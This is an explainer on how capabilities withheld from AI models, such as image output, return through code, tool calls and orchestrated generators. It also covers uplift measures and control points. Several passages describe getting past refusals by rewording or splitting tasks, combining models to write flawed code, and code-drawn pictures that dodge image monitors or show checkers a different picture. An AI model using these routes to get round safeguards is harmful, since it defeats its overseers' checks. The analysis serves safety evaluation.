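# Withheld AI capabilities that return through code, tools and other models

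## What it means to withhold a capability, and how it can return

A withheld capability is an ability that an AI developer leaves out of a model, trains the model to refuse, or reserves for selected users. The ability can return when people use the model with other software. For example, Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, accepts text and images but outputs only text. According to Anthropic's help page *Can Claude produce images?*, Claude "doesn't generate photos or illustrations the way image-generation ...". But if a user asks for a diagram of a canal lock, Claude can write the diagram as code, and the chat window turns that code into a picture.

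More important abilities than drawing diagrams can return in similar ways. Some assistants will not name the person in a photograph, and some models were trained without hazardous biology data, but people can connect both to search engines, documents and other models. Each case raises four questions: what the developer withheld, how it returned, how good and how costly the returned version was, and where someone could still refuse. Why the developer withheld the ability is a separate question, and the answer is often not public. Anthropic, for example, gives no reason for the missing image output, which might reflect safety, cost, or what the company wanted to build.

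### Four ways to withhold an ability

The simplest way to withhold a capability is never to train it. Developers can leave out a whole modality, meaning a kind of input or output such as text, images, audio or video. A model that has only learned to output text has no hidden image output for a prompt to unlock.

Data filtering is a narrower method, in which the developer trains the model as usual but removes chosen material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, describes the usual means as keyword filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) that look for documents on, say, weapons development. A wide filter also removes useful knowledge, because vaccine makers and attackers use the same pathogen research. A narrow filter may not keep the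 ability out. A model can sometimes piece it together from harmless material, and anyone who has the missing documents can paste them into the prompt or train the model further on them.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests but doesn't remove its ability to fulfil them. Developers show the model examples of declined requests, or reward it for declining, until it does so by itself. The Frontier Model Forum says that current methods change only surface behaviour, and that a few dozen harmful examples in later training are sometimes enough to undo them. Users can also get past a refusal by rewording a request or breaking it into steps. If developers train harder against this, the model may start to decline ordinary medical questions.

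The last way is to restrict access. The model keeps the ability, but only some people can use it. A developer might check identities, sell different tiers, or release the model in stages. It might, for example, give verified medical researchers a version that discusses pathogens more freely than the public one. Access rules can also limit the model itself, for example by confining it to a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to outside systems.

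The method a developer uses to withhold a capability matters because different methods fail in different ways. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past refusals, can work on a model that could give the answer but refuses. It won't help with a model that never learned the answer, though supplying the right documents might. A borrowed login gets around an access rule but doesn't fill a gap in the model's training.

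### The model and the system around it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models from systems, which people confuse in everyday speech. GPT-5 is a model, a program that takes in text, images and audio and produces an output. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

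Much of what an AI system can do beyond its model's own abilities comes from its harness, the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding and give the example of a calculator. Connecting a model to a calculator app makes the system better at arithmetic without improving the model. A developer who leaves an ability out of a model therefore ensures only that the model lacks it, and a system built on that model may still have it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this idea furthest in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures do belong in the model.

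### Three routes of return

The model produced the canal-lock diagram by writing code that was then rendered, or turned into a visible picture. For this, a model writes in a format such as SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), which describes a picture as shapes, coordinates and colours, and a browser draws it. For example, a yellow sun takes one line of text that gives a circle's centre, radius and colour.

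Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork* describes flowcharts and charts with working buttons and sliders, which users can revise by asking or save as files. They appear in the web and desktop apps, but the iPhone and Android apps don't render them, so someone using Claude on a phone may get no diagram. Drawings made this way tend to look rigid, with uniform and overly precise shapes, according to *SketchAgent* by Vinker, Rott Shaham and colleagues, so the method suits circuit diagrams better than watercolours.

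Another route is the tool call, a structured request from a model for outside software to do something and return the result. Anthropic's developer documentation uses the example of a weather lookup. A model whose training ended months ago cannot know whether it is raining in Lisbon, so the application sends it the user's question along with a description of a weather tool and the inputs the tool takes. The model outputs the tool's name and the word "Lisbon" in a fixed format, then stops. Ordinary software reads the request, looks up the weather and sends back the result, which the model uses to write its reply.

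According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The company that built the application runs most tools. Anthropic can run web search and code execution, and its servers may carry out several searches in a row before the application receives anything. Each call to an application's own tool requires at least one extra round trip, which is trivial for a weather report but adds up over a long task.

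The software that receives a model's request may itself be a model. Vinker and colleagues mention that ChatGPT made pictures by calling DALL-E 3, a separate image generator. OpenAI writes in its developer documentation that the main language model (GPT-5.5 in its example) rewrites the user's prompt before the image model draws anything. A request for "a harbour at dusk" might reach the image model as a full paragraph about light, boats and composition. A model is called an orchestrator when it splits up a task in this way, hands the parts to other models or tools, and assembles the results. The orchestrator usually sends its requests as tool calls, as in the weather lookup. Unlike a weather service, though, the second model has learned abilities of its own and may refuse some requests.

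All three routes differ from native generation, where a model produces a modality, such as images, directly, without code or a second model. In March 2025 OpenAI switched ChatGPT's image generation to this method. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation that is built into GPT-4o, can draw on everything the model knows, and can put legible text into a picture.

Conversely, a model that outputs only pictures can answer a written question by drawing the words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) relies on this ability to test whether the company's new image models had dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking. OpenAI took test questions written for language models, instructed the image models to draw a picture containing their working and a final answer, and graded the answer in the picture. Neither model reached the level that OpenAI classes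 as "High" capability in either field.

### Measuring what came back

Two measures are useful here, and people easily confuse them. The combination gain is the success rate of models used together minus that of the best one used alone. For two models A and B:

Combination gain = P(A and B together) − the larger of P(A) and P(B)

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether two models could together produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone can download, succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. Together they succeeded 42.7% of the time, a combination gain of 39.4 percentage points. The 3.3% comes from a run in which Llama worked through the task in steps by itself. A fair comparison needs that run because some of the gain might otherwise come from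 splitting up the task rather than from adding the second model.

Marginal uplift compares a model with the rest of the world:

Marginal uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it, using everything else available)

"Everything else" includes books, search engines, friends and the models that already exist. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the similar idea of marginal risk, which is how much openly released models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. To measure uplift, researchers give one group the model and another group only the baseline tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of novices who work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without a model.

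An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose that 60% of people who try to repair a dishwasher succeed with the manual, some videos and a call to a friend, and that 62% succeed when they also have an AI assistant. The whole system is capable, but the model adds only two percentage points to the success rate. Crediting the model with the full 62% would overstate its contribution about thirtyfold. A difference this small is also hard to detect. A trial would need roughly 9,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

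An uplift of two percentage points can also matter more in one case than in another. If the success rate for fixing a dishwasher rises from 60% to 62%, that barely changes who can do it. A rise from 0% to 2% means that something nobody could do now works once in fifty attempts, which matters a great deal if the task is building a weapon. Any report of uplift should therefore include the starting rate and the harm a single success would do.

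The two measures can also differ. A pair of models may show a large combination gain on a task that any competent programmer can do by hand in an hour, but the marginal uplift for a programmer is then close to zero.

The choice of baseline is the part most open to argument. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but warns against relying on that comparison alone. In the invented example, suppose five models are released in succession, each two points better than the last. Each increase looks negligible, but together they raise the success rate from 60% to 70%. The problem is worst for open-weight models because anyone can download their weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), so nobody can withdraw a release once the total increase has grown too high.

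Safeguards can reduce risk by making misuse take longer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might calculate this effect. The developer first estimates the risk without the assistant, based on how long a novice would need to cause the harm and how many novices would spend that long. The developer then estimates the risk with an assistant that has no safeguards, and tests the safeguards to find how much time people must spend looking for ways around them and how far this lowers the risk. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without the assistant. On this view, a refusal that people can get around is still useful if getting around it takes more time than most of them will spend.

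### Control points

A control point is a place in a system where someone can inspect a request or a result and refuse it. Each route by which a withheld capability can return creates new control points, because it passes work from one piece of software to another. For example, the owner of a weather tool can refuse to run a lookup, and the owner of a chat app can refuse to render a drawing.

OpenAI's image system uses several checks in a row. Before a request reaches the image model, a language model checks it against OpenAI's policies and may refuse it. A separate monitoring model then examines all incoming text and images, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. With the main new image model, 77.0% of these prompts led to a harmless picture, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% got a forbidden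 image through. Automated graders labeled the results, and ordinary users send such prompts far less often, so the figures don't measure how often the system fails in daily use.

Those checks cover only one path. A picture that a language model writes as SVG never goes through the image generator, so the image monitor does not check it unless the company also screens rendered code. Bengio and colleagues describe the general remedy as defence-in-depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others remain. This works less well against someone who divides up a task, because each safeguard may correctly assess the piece it receives and still miss the harm in the whole. The Frontier Model Forum notes that language models used as classifiers are easy to get past when a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

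Developers lose most of their means of controlling a model when they release its weights. Kapoor and colleagues explain that a developer cannot revoke copies people already have and, by default, cannot see how they are used. Companies that host open models for others know which model is running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but this would not cover people who run the model on their own machines.

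## Text-output models that draw by writing code

Claude has no image output, but it can make a poster, a cartoon or an animation by writing code that other software renders. Anthropic uses SVG and HTML for the visuals in Claude's chat window, a feature it labels a beta. A diagram of a canal lock is easy to draw this way because it consists of boxes, lines and labels. By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were publishing nearly photorealistic pictures that Claude had made the same way.

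Models that output only text can also use code to produce media other than still images. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable public model, lists simulations, animations and educational videos with sound, all of which the model makes in code. This works because a program can compute sound waves as well as pictures.

### A boat in seven lines

An SVG file is a list of shapes. These seven lines, pasted into a web page, draw a sailing boat under a yellow sun:

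```
<svg viewBox="0 0 512 512">
<rect width="512" height="512" fill="skyblue"/>
<circle cx="400" cy="110" r="50" fill="gold"/>
<rect y="340" width="512" height="172" fill="teal"/>
<polygon points="250,120 250,320 130,320" fill="white"/>
<polygon points="120,330 380,330 330,390 170,390" fill="brown"/>
</svg>
```

The first line sets up a canvas 512 units wide and 512 high. Positions are measured from the top left corner, so a larger second number means a lower point. The browser paints the shapes in order, each on top of the ones before it: sky, sun, sea, a triangular sail and a hull with four corners. Lowering the number 400 is enough to move the sun to the left.

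The whole drawing takes about 300 characters. A picture of the same size made of pixels, the small coloured squares on a screen, needs far more numbers, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue:

512 × 512 pixels × 3 colours = 786,432 values

That is about 2,600 values for every character of SVG. A text model could in principle write out the colour values one by one, but Claude Fable 5 can output at most 128,000 tokens (short chunks of text), according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the model's release. At one token per colour value, it would stop after about a sixth of the picture. The complete list would cost about $31 at $40 per million output tokens, the price that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives for the newer version. SVG avoids the problem because the browser fills in the pixels.

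The comparison slightly favours code over pixels, because the boat has large areas of a single colour, which ordinary image compression also stores compactly. Reproducing a photograph of a real boat in code would take thousands of shapes for its ripples, ropes and rust. *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (Willison, 2026) describes a more typical drawing. The programmer Simon Willison asks new models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 used 1,998 tokens, took 23.8 seconds and cost about 10 cents. It produced a flat, tidy cartoon with an orange beak and a few motion lines.

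Besides SVG, a model can write an ordinary program that issues drawing commands. A program can contain loops, so a few lines can draw a thousand raindrops. Martin Breuss tested this approach in *Claude Fable 5.1 Draws a Python Reading a Book* with Python's turtle module, a teaching tool in which code steers a pen across the screen.

### From a unicorn to a poster

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 that could neither read nor produce images. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in scientific papers. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, their paper on the tests, reports that the model drew a crude animal from simple shapes. They then altered the code, deleted the part that drew the horn, and asked the model to put the horn back, and it placed the horn on the head. The model had learned only from text,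 but it could evidently work out where the parts of an animal belong.

Models kept improving at such drawings, though for a long time their shapes remained uniform and overly precise, as Vinker and colleagues had noticed. Willison's pelican became a popular informal test, partly because nobody expected a model to have seen many pelicans on bicycles. In 2025, models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other work. By July 2026 Willison was losing faith in that connection, and he now finds the test most useful for comparing models in the same family, or the same model at different effort settings.

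These models have improved enough since the summer of 2026 to change how people use them. In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) describes a 1970s-style SVG poster that Google's Gemini 4 Neon made for him about the kākāpō, a flightless New Zealand parrot. The poster had curved lettering, a starry sky and a plump green bird on a branch. It also included statistics about the recovery programme, which the model had looked up through Google searches. Willison checked the statistics and all were correct.

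### Writing, rendering, looking, correcting

The boat above is drawn incorrectly, with a gap between the sail and the hull. The lower edge of the sail is at height 320 and the top of the hull is at 330, so a strip of sky shows between them. The browser still draws the picture because the code is valid. A person looking at the picture sees the gap at once, but a model that has only the code would have to compare the two numbers, and a drawing with several hundred shapes contains thousands of such pairs.

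The usual remedy is a loop in which the model writes the code, software renders it, and the model receives the picture as an image input and corrects the code. For the boat, the correction is to change 320 to 330 in two places. The loop needs a model that accepts images, as Claude does, and a harness that sends the picture back.

Claude drew the pictures in *fablepaint*, an online gallery, by writing code, and it also wrote the paint programs it used. The most elaborate pictures imitate Japanese woodblock prints and show the Pacific Northwest at night. For each of these, Claude made three small sketches in three tones, developed one using measurements from reference pictures, then criticised the result and revised it once. The gallery also shows a heron and a ferry that Claude drew from memory beside versions it drew after looking at photographs. A model can therefore use its image input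 to learn what a heron looks like and to check whether it has drawn one.

TryAI's *"Drawing" the Mona Lisa with GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, and Grok* (2026) describes a more restricted version of the loop. The company gave four models a blank canvas and coloured-pencil tools. Each model could choose a colour, tip width and pressure; draw, smudge and erase strokes; and call a tool to view the canvas. Each copied two famous paintings and drew five pictures from written prompts. TryAI scored the copies by a fixed measure but warned readers not to treat the exercise as an objective test of ability.

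When a model cannot see what it has drawn, its errors are predictable. Karo Zieminski (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, gave the model seven design briefs on the day of its release and found that it "designs blind", placing shapes by coordinates without seeing the result. Sending back one screenshot fixed most of the errors. Willison had the same trouble with the kākāpō poster because Google's AI Studio, where he made it, does not render SVG. The model could not see that some text had overflowed its label, so Willison had to send it pictures of the faulty spots. Text is a common source of errors because a word's width depends on the font, and the model has to guess the width before it is measured.

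Animation is even harder because Claude can examine still images but cannot watch video. A ball that jerks mid-bounce may look fine in every frame the model receives. Zieminski suggests asking for a strip of frames side by side, which makes uneven spacing in the motion visible.

A model's image understanding limits how much the loop can help, because a model that misreads the picture will correct the wrong thing or stop too early. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* judged that neither company's models were very good at it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, released five months later, has better vision, which may partly explain why its pictures improved.

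### The Fable 5.2 paintings

Claude Fable 5.2 makes images by writing a program that paints with simulated brushstrokes, whereas most image generators start with random noise and refine it into a picture. TecStudio's *Claude Fable 5.2 pinta imagens com centenas de milhares de pinceladas simuladas* (2026), a Brazilian news article that relays a report in The Decoder, describes several examples that Anthropic employees published within a week of the model's release.

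Jake Eaton, a developer at Anthropic, published a photorealistic painting by Fable of a shopping cart in a parking garage, with sunlight falling across the wall. It has about 700,000 simulated brushstrokes. Eaton said that Fable used no external image model and had no picture to copy or trace. Other paintings show a yellow slide in a playground and a dinner table after the meal, with a wine stain on the cloth. Fable made each painting by writing a Python program of 1,000 to 2,000 lines that controls an engine simulating wet paint and canvas texture.

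The program drew 700,000 strokes from at most 2,000 lines of code, an average of at least 350 strokes per line. Claude must therefore have written rules and used loops to carry them out, rather than specifying each stroke. One rule might fill a patch of concrete with many short grey strokes that vary a little in direction and tone. The strokes also outnumber the pixels in a 512 by 512 picture by more than two to one. At that density a brushstroke can be as fine as the detail in a photograph, which helps explain the realism, although Claude still had to get the perspective, light and shadow right.

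Eaton also had the model invent artists, each with a life story and a style. He was responding to criticism that pictures by an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, looked like imitations of existing works. He could steer the painting with comments as it developed, so the pictures may differ from what the model would make from a single prompt.

Michael Graczyk, an engineer at Anthropic, tried something closer to painting by hand. He asked Claude for a bird at sunrise and required it to give every stroke as a line of coordinates, with no way to undo one. The finished picture has 111 strokes. When the bird's back came out too thin, Claude painted a wider stroke over it, and the loose marks at the edges looked like ruffled feathers. In another painting, of 280 strokes, Claude added a lighting effect too late, spattered paint over some tubes and a glass on a table, and then repainted them. These corrections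 show the loop more clearly than the parking garage does, because a viewer can follow each stroke and repair.

Anthropic's own employees made, selected and published all of these pictures. TecStudio does not report the number of discarded attempts, the running time or the cost. One good painting shows that the method can produce photorealism, but it does not show how often a user would get the same quality. It is also unclear who wrote the painting engine. If Eaton supplied it, some of the credit for the wet paint and canvas belongs to that software.

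*fablepaint* is easier to check because its repository includes the paint programs and the script behind every picture. But its woodblock style uses flat colour and strong outlines, so it cannot confirm the photorealism.

At Fable 5.2's price, writing a 2,000-line Python program once costs roughly a dollar, assuming an average of 12 tokens per line, or 24,000 tokens in total. Reasoning, rejected drafts and repeated looks at the canvas would raise the cost, perhaps to many times that amount.

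On the day of the model's release, Zieminski concluded that it produced "No photos, no textures, no brushwork," which was a fair description of its output for seven ordinary design briefs. A few days later, Anthropic's employees got brushwork from the same model with a painting engine, more steps and more feedback. A short test with simple prompts cannot establish that a model lacks an ability, because it shows only what the model does readily.

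### Training an open model to paint watercolours

Fable is a very large model whose weights are not public, but a smaller open-weight model can learn a narrower version of its painting skill. In August 2026 the designer Surya Narreddi published a video of watercolours that a language model had painted by writing JavaScript. He had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that score higher. Narreddi did not release his code or models, so an engineer tried to reproduce the work in the open. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes that attempt.

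The model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, drew only one subject, a peach hibiscus. It wrote its programs for p5.brush, a library that simulates paint. Much of the painted look comes from the library, which makes pigment bleed past the edge of a shape and gives the paper a texture. The prompt allowed only ten of the library's 47 functions, which limited the model to filled shapes with watercolour edges. It left out hatching and custom brushes, which would have spoiled the look.

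At each training step the model wrote eight programs, and a browser on a separate server rendered them. The training software then gave each painting a reward from four terms:

Reward = 0.05 × gate + 0.05 × length + 0.60 × judge + 0.30 × HPSv3

The gate checks that the program runs, paints something on the canvas and does not use tricks to raise its score, such as writing text on the image. The length term slightly favours longer programs. HPSv3 is an open model that predicts how much people would like an image, based on many human choices between pairs of images.

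The judge's score carries the most weight in the reward. The judge is a vision model that compares the new painting with each of four reference paintings twice, reversing the order the second time. Its score is the share of these eight comparisons that the new painting wins. Six wins give a score of 0.75, which adds 0.45 to the reward. After scoring all eight paintings, the training software adjusts the model being trained to make it more likely to write programs like those that produced the better paintings.

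The engineer chose the references by hand. Four other open-weight models had painted hibiscus flowers from photographs, with written criticism from a vision model over three rounds. The engineer rated the results and kept 178, sorted into "love" and "okay". The judge term therefore measures closeness to one person's taste, while HPSv3 measures something more like average taste. Three training runs divided the weight between them differently:

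| Run | Weight of judge | Weight of HPSv3 | Steps | Mean reward, first third | Mean reward, final third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 only | 0.00 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HPSv3-led | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Judge-led | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The rise in score within each run is informative, but the final scores can't be compared across runs because each run used a different formula. The HPSv3-led run scored highest, yet the engineer found the judge-led paintings the most varied and interesting. Scores from single steps are also unreliable. In the judge-led run, one step scored half a point below the previous one, mostly because the references sampled for the judge were the hardest of the run, though the paintings looked about equally good.

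Much of the gain came from avoiding failures. Paintings with a reward under 0.3, such as blank canvases and shapeless washes, fell from 99 in the first third of the judge-led run to 16 in the last third. At eight paintings per step, they went from roughly a third of all paintings to about one in twenty. When HPSv3 was the only judge of quality, the good paintings hardly improved. Adding the comparison with references made the best paintings better too, and doubled the share of the canvas covered with paint.

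The model wrote a program for each painting but never saw the resulting image, and its only feedback was a number. Hugging Face names a loop with visual feedback as the first thing to try next. The reference paintings are some evidence that this would help, since later rounds of criticism produced better ones. The training also made the paintings more alike, because it used one flower as the subject and one collection of references, and the model was not rewarded for painting anything else.

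Each of the 110-step runs took about 34 hours on one H200, an Nvidia processor for data centres, and the 60-step run took 18 hours. The three finished runs took about 86 hours in total, not counting earlier failed runs. Several early runs showed no improvement until the engineer raised the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, and fixed some other settings.

Besides the processor, the training needed a second powerful machine to run HPSv3 the whole time, a paid service for the judge, and another server to render the paintings. Hugging Face warns that a scorer can cost more than the training that uses it. Rendering a single painting took 69 to 96 seconds, and rendering took up 70 to 80% of the time in each step.

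Qwen had some ability to paint before the experiment, since even its early paintings earned a fair reward. Hugging Face acknowledges that the strongest models can already paint watercolours in code from a prompt, and Willison got one of a pelican from Claude Fable 5 with a single sentence. Training made Qwen, a smaller model, more reliable and moved it towards a chosen style. The engineer has published the references, the training code and the finished models. In a side experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of the main one, already wrote programs that passed the gate.

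### What code does better than an image model

Willison argues that a picture drawn with code is often more useful than one from an image model, mainly because people can edit it. He could correct a word in the kākāpō poster by editing the SVG file, or open the file in a drawing program and move the bird. An image model produces a flat grid of pixels, so a user can describe a change in words or mark the area to change, but cannot move a single element directly.

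Code also has an advantage in lettering because it uses real fonts, so every letter "a" in a poster has the same shape, whereas an image model draws each letter as part of the picture and may vary it. Willison notes that image models have become much better at preserving details over several rounds of editing, but he still sees odd glitches when he zooms in.

Willison also points out that a model with access to a computer can go beyond SVG and write web pages, PDF files, or scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program. Video game developers use models this way to make characters, textures and scenery, and can get variations later by having the model change the code. Willison prefers code for diagrams, posters, interface parts and game assets, but still sees a place for image models in making photorealistic pictures.

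The parking garage painting shows that code can reach photorealism at least sometimes, but it does little to change that advice. An image model is made for the task and needs no painting engine. Editing, the main advantage of code, is also less useful in such a painting. A user can select the boat's sail and recolour it, but there is little use in selecting one of the painting's 700,000 strokes. To change the scene, the user would have to change the rules in the program and paint it again.

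Some people combine code with an image model. For claudia.gallery's *Fable* (2026), a four-minute film, Claude painted 13 background plates in SVG, and an image model then rebuilt them as pop-up-book pages and life-size sets. The film's 61 stills from the image model cost $7.93 in total. That is about 13 cents each, close to what Willison paid for one flat pelican drawn with code, so code is not necessarily cheaper.

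TryAI and Breuss compared models with one another, and Willison used drawings of pelicans to compare related models. None of these tests gave an image model and a code-writing model the same brief and had judges rate the results without knowing which was which. A fair comparison would include several kinds of brief, because the answer probably differs between a bar chart and a portrait. It would also report the number of attempts and the cost, which are missing for the published paintings.

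Anthropic's lack of an image generator now matters less commercially, whatever the reason for it. Willison admits he was once convinced that a specialist image model was necessary, and he thought the company had "a serious product gap" because business customers need presentations and its competitors had good image models. Claude now makes presentations and website designs in code, and Anthropic sells a design product, Claude Design, built on this ability. This is a welcome result for Anthropic if it left out image generation purely as a product decision, but if it also hoped to avoid the harms of generated pictures, it has to consider which of those harms return when Claude draws with code.

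### Harms that come back with the pictures

Misleading charts are the easiest case, because code draws charts better than it draws anything else. If a firm's sales rise from 98 to 100, the second bar is 2% taller than the first on an axis that starts at zero, but three times as tall on an axis that starts at 97. An image filter would not flag the second chart, which contains only two rectangles and correct numbers. To catch it, a checker would have to compare the drawing with the data and consider what the reader will conclude.

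Hateful symbols are also easy to draw, since many are simple geometric figures. An SVG file can define a swastika as a short list of corner points without containing any offensive words, so a filter that reads only text could easily miss it. The model is better placed to refuse, because the request usually makes clear what the drawing will show. This protection is weaker if a user asks for rectangles at given positions without naming the symbol.

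Code may be better suited than an image model to forging documents. A convincing fake invoice or certificate needs straight lines, consistent lettering and exact alignment, all of which code produces. The features that make Willison's posters easy to correct would also let a forger change the name and date on each copy.

With likenesses of real people, the risk depends more on image quality. A recognisable caricature takes only a few curves and may be legitimate political cartooning, but a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe requires a convincing face and a natural scene. TecStudio describes paintings of a shopping cart, a slide, a dinner table and a bird, so it is unclear whether Fable could paint a particular person well enough to deceive anyone. Faces are especially difficult because people notice small errors in them. However, the parking garage scene shows that light, texture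 and perspective are no longer reliable obstacles.

VFIG's developers judged safeguards unnecessary for the research model, which produces figures as SVG, because it makes no natural images (pictures that resemble photographs). This may be reasonable for VFIG, but it is a poor rule for text-output models in general. Fable also outputs only text, yet its code produced a scene that looks like a photograph. Pictures also don't have to look natural to be harmful, since a misleading chart, a swastika or a forged certificate works as flat shapes.

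For most of these harms, the models probably add little to what people can already do. Anyone can cut off the axis of a chart in a spreadsheet, copy a hateful symbol from a website, or make a fake photograph with an image generator that runs on a home computer, so there is little reason to fake a photograph by simulating 700,000 brushstrokes. The models could help more when someone wants many pictures, each adapted to a different recipient, because a program can produce the variations with almost no extra work.

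Pictures drawn by code are harder to check than those from an image generator, because a company that runs a text model may send only the code, so the picture first appears in the user's browser. An SVG renders in a moment, so the company could feasibly render and check many drawings before sending them. This could be slow for heavier programs, as suggested by the watercolours that took over a minute each.

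Checking the picture once may also miss something, because the same program can draw different pictures. Willison's watercolour pelican changes slightly on every run because the program uses randomness. An interactive chart changes when the user moves a slider, and a program could show one picture to a checker and another after a click. The checker would have to read the code as well as look at the picture. Even then, a user who receives harmless code can edit it afterwards, as Willison does with his posters.

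OpenAI has measured how often forbidden pictures get past the checks on its image generator. No comparable test of pictures drawn with code appears to be public, and the safeguards that Anthropic highlights for Fable 5.2 concern cybersecurity and biology. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give a model the prompts that people use against image generators, ask it to answer in SVG or Python, render the output, and grade the pictures. They would need to allow several rounds of feedback and supply a painting engine, because Fable's ordinary design work showed little of what it could paint with both.

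Once someone downloads an open-weight model, the company's checks no longer apply, and only that person can refuse a use. The watercolour project has a gate that inspects each program and picture, but it is there to stop the model from cheating on its score, and anyone who copies the project can remove it. Hugging Face points out that swapping the reference pictures would change what the model learns without changing the code. Someone could train a model on birds instead of hibiscus flowers, or on propaganda posters.

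## A language model that directs image, video and music generators

Besides drawing in code, Claude can ask an image, video or music generator for what it needs, look at the result and ask for changes. Claude used generators for most of *Fable*, a four-minute music film from November 2026. The credits name Claude Fable 5.2 as writer, painter and director, though the model outputs only text.

### Making the film

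In *Fable*, a character named Claudia sings as she moves through a pop-up book of nursery tales. Claude wrote the lyrics, drew the background plates in SVG and ran the production. Suno, a music generator, produced the song. GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, an OpenAI image model, made 61 stills, including rebuilt versions of the plates and the first and last frames of shots. Seedance 2.5, a video model from ByteDance, generated the footage of Claudia in these sets, in time with the recorded vocal. Claude drew and animated one passage, a silhouette film, in code without using a generator.

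The human director, who goes by anabology, wrote a brief, approved Claude's plan and gave one note on the first version, which was that the song was wrong. Claude had picked one of Suno's fourteen takes without hearing it, and claudia.gallery describes that take as the worst of the fourteen. The director chose a different take by ear for the final version. Claudia's movements had to match the new vocal, so Claude kept only three shots and had the rest filmed again. The first version had taken five hours and eight minutes, and the second took three hours and one minute.

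anabology had no notes on the pictures in either version. Claude can look at a still and correct it, but it had no way to judge a singer. A model that lacks a modality can order work in it from a generator, but someone else may have to say whether the work is any good.

The makers put the cost at about $210 at list prices. The stills cost $7.93 and 84 video takes cost $202.23, or about $2.41 each. These two items account for the whole total, so it seems to leave out the Suno song, Claude's own usage and anabology's time. It also leaves out 23 takes made for the first version in the app of Higgsfield, a company that gives access to video models. The two versions have 46 and 49 shots and used 107 takes in all, so Claude did not get its results by ordering hundreds of clips and keeping the best.

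Claude seems to deserve the credit for the production work. But *Fable* is the tenth film that anabology has directed with the same character, Claudia, so Claude did not have to invent her. It is also a fan work that its makers chose to publish, so it can't show how often a similar brief would lead to a film worth watching.

### One tool call, step by step

The weather lookup described earlier needed one request and one answer. Directing a generator usually takes several rounds, because a picture can be wrong in ways that a temperature can't. Suppose Claude needs a still image of a paper cottage.

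As with the weather tool, the application first gives Claude a description of the image tool. The description includes a schema, which is a list of the inputs the tool accepts. Claude doesn't see the generator's code or weights, so it relies on this description and on whatever it learned about such generators in training. It then writes a request like this one:

```
{
  "id": "request_12",
  "name": "make_image",
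  "input": {
    "prompt": "A paper cottage in a pop-up book, lit by one lamp",
    "size": "1536x1024"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains the three parts of a tool call. The name selects the tool, the input has to fit the tool's schema, and the id lets the application match each result to its request, which matters when Claude requests several images at once.

When a developer writes a tool that calls another company's image generator, the tool runs in the developer's own application. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* calls this a client tool. The application reads the model's request, sends the prompt to the generator under the developer's account, and receives an image file. It then adds the image to the conversation as the result of that request.

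Claude can now compare the picture with the plan. If the cottage has two lamps, Claude writes another request with a new id and a more exact prompt, and may attach the first picture as a reference. The loop ends when Claude accepts a picture or the application reaches a limit on rounds or spending.

Developers don't have to write all of this themselves. A connector is a ready-made link between an assistant and an outside service, which a user can switch on without programming. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for how services describe their tools to assistants and exchange requests and results with them.

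*Candela*, a short romantic film, used an MCP link of this kind. According to Magnific's *Inside the Candela workflow*, the company's film team ran the whole production from Claude, which could reach all of Magnific's generators from one conversation. The team directed each stage and edited the footage, so its members made far more of the decisions than anabology did. Magnific sells these tools, so its account is partly an advertisement.

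### From a fixed plan to a loop

Language models were directing other models before MCP existed. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) connected ChatGPT to the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. ChatGPT could handle only text at the time, so it relied on the other models to interpret images and to generate images and speech.

HuggingGPT worked in four stages. One of its examples starts from a photograph and asks for a new picture of a girl reading a book, in the same pose as the person in the photograph:

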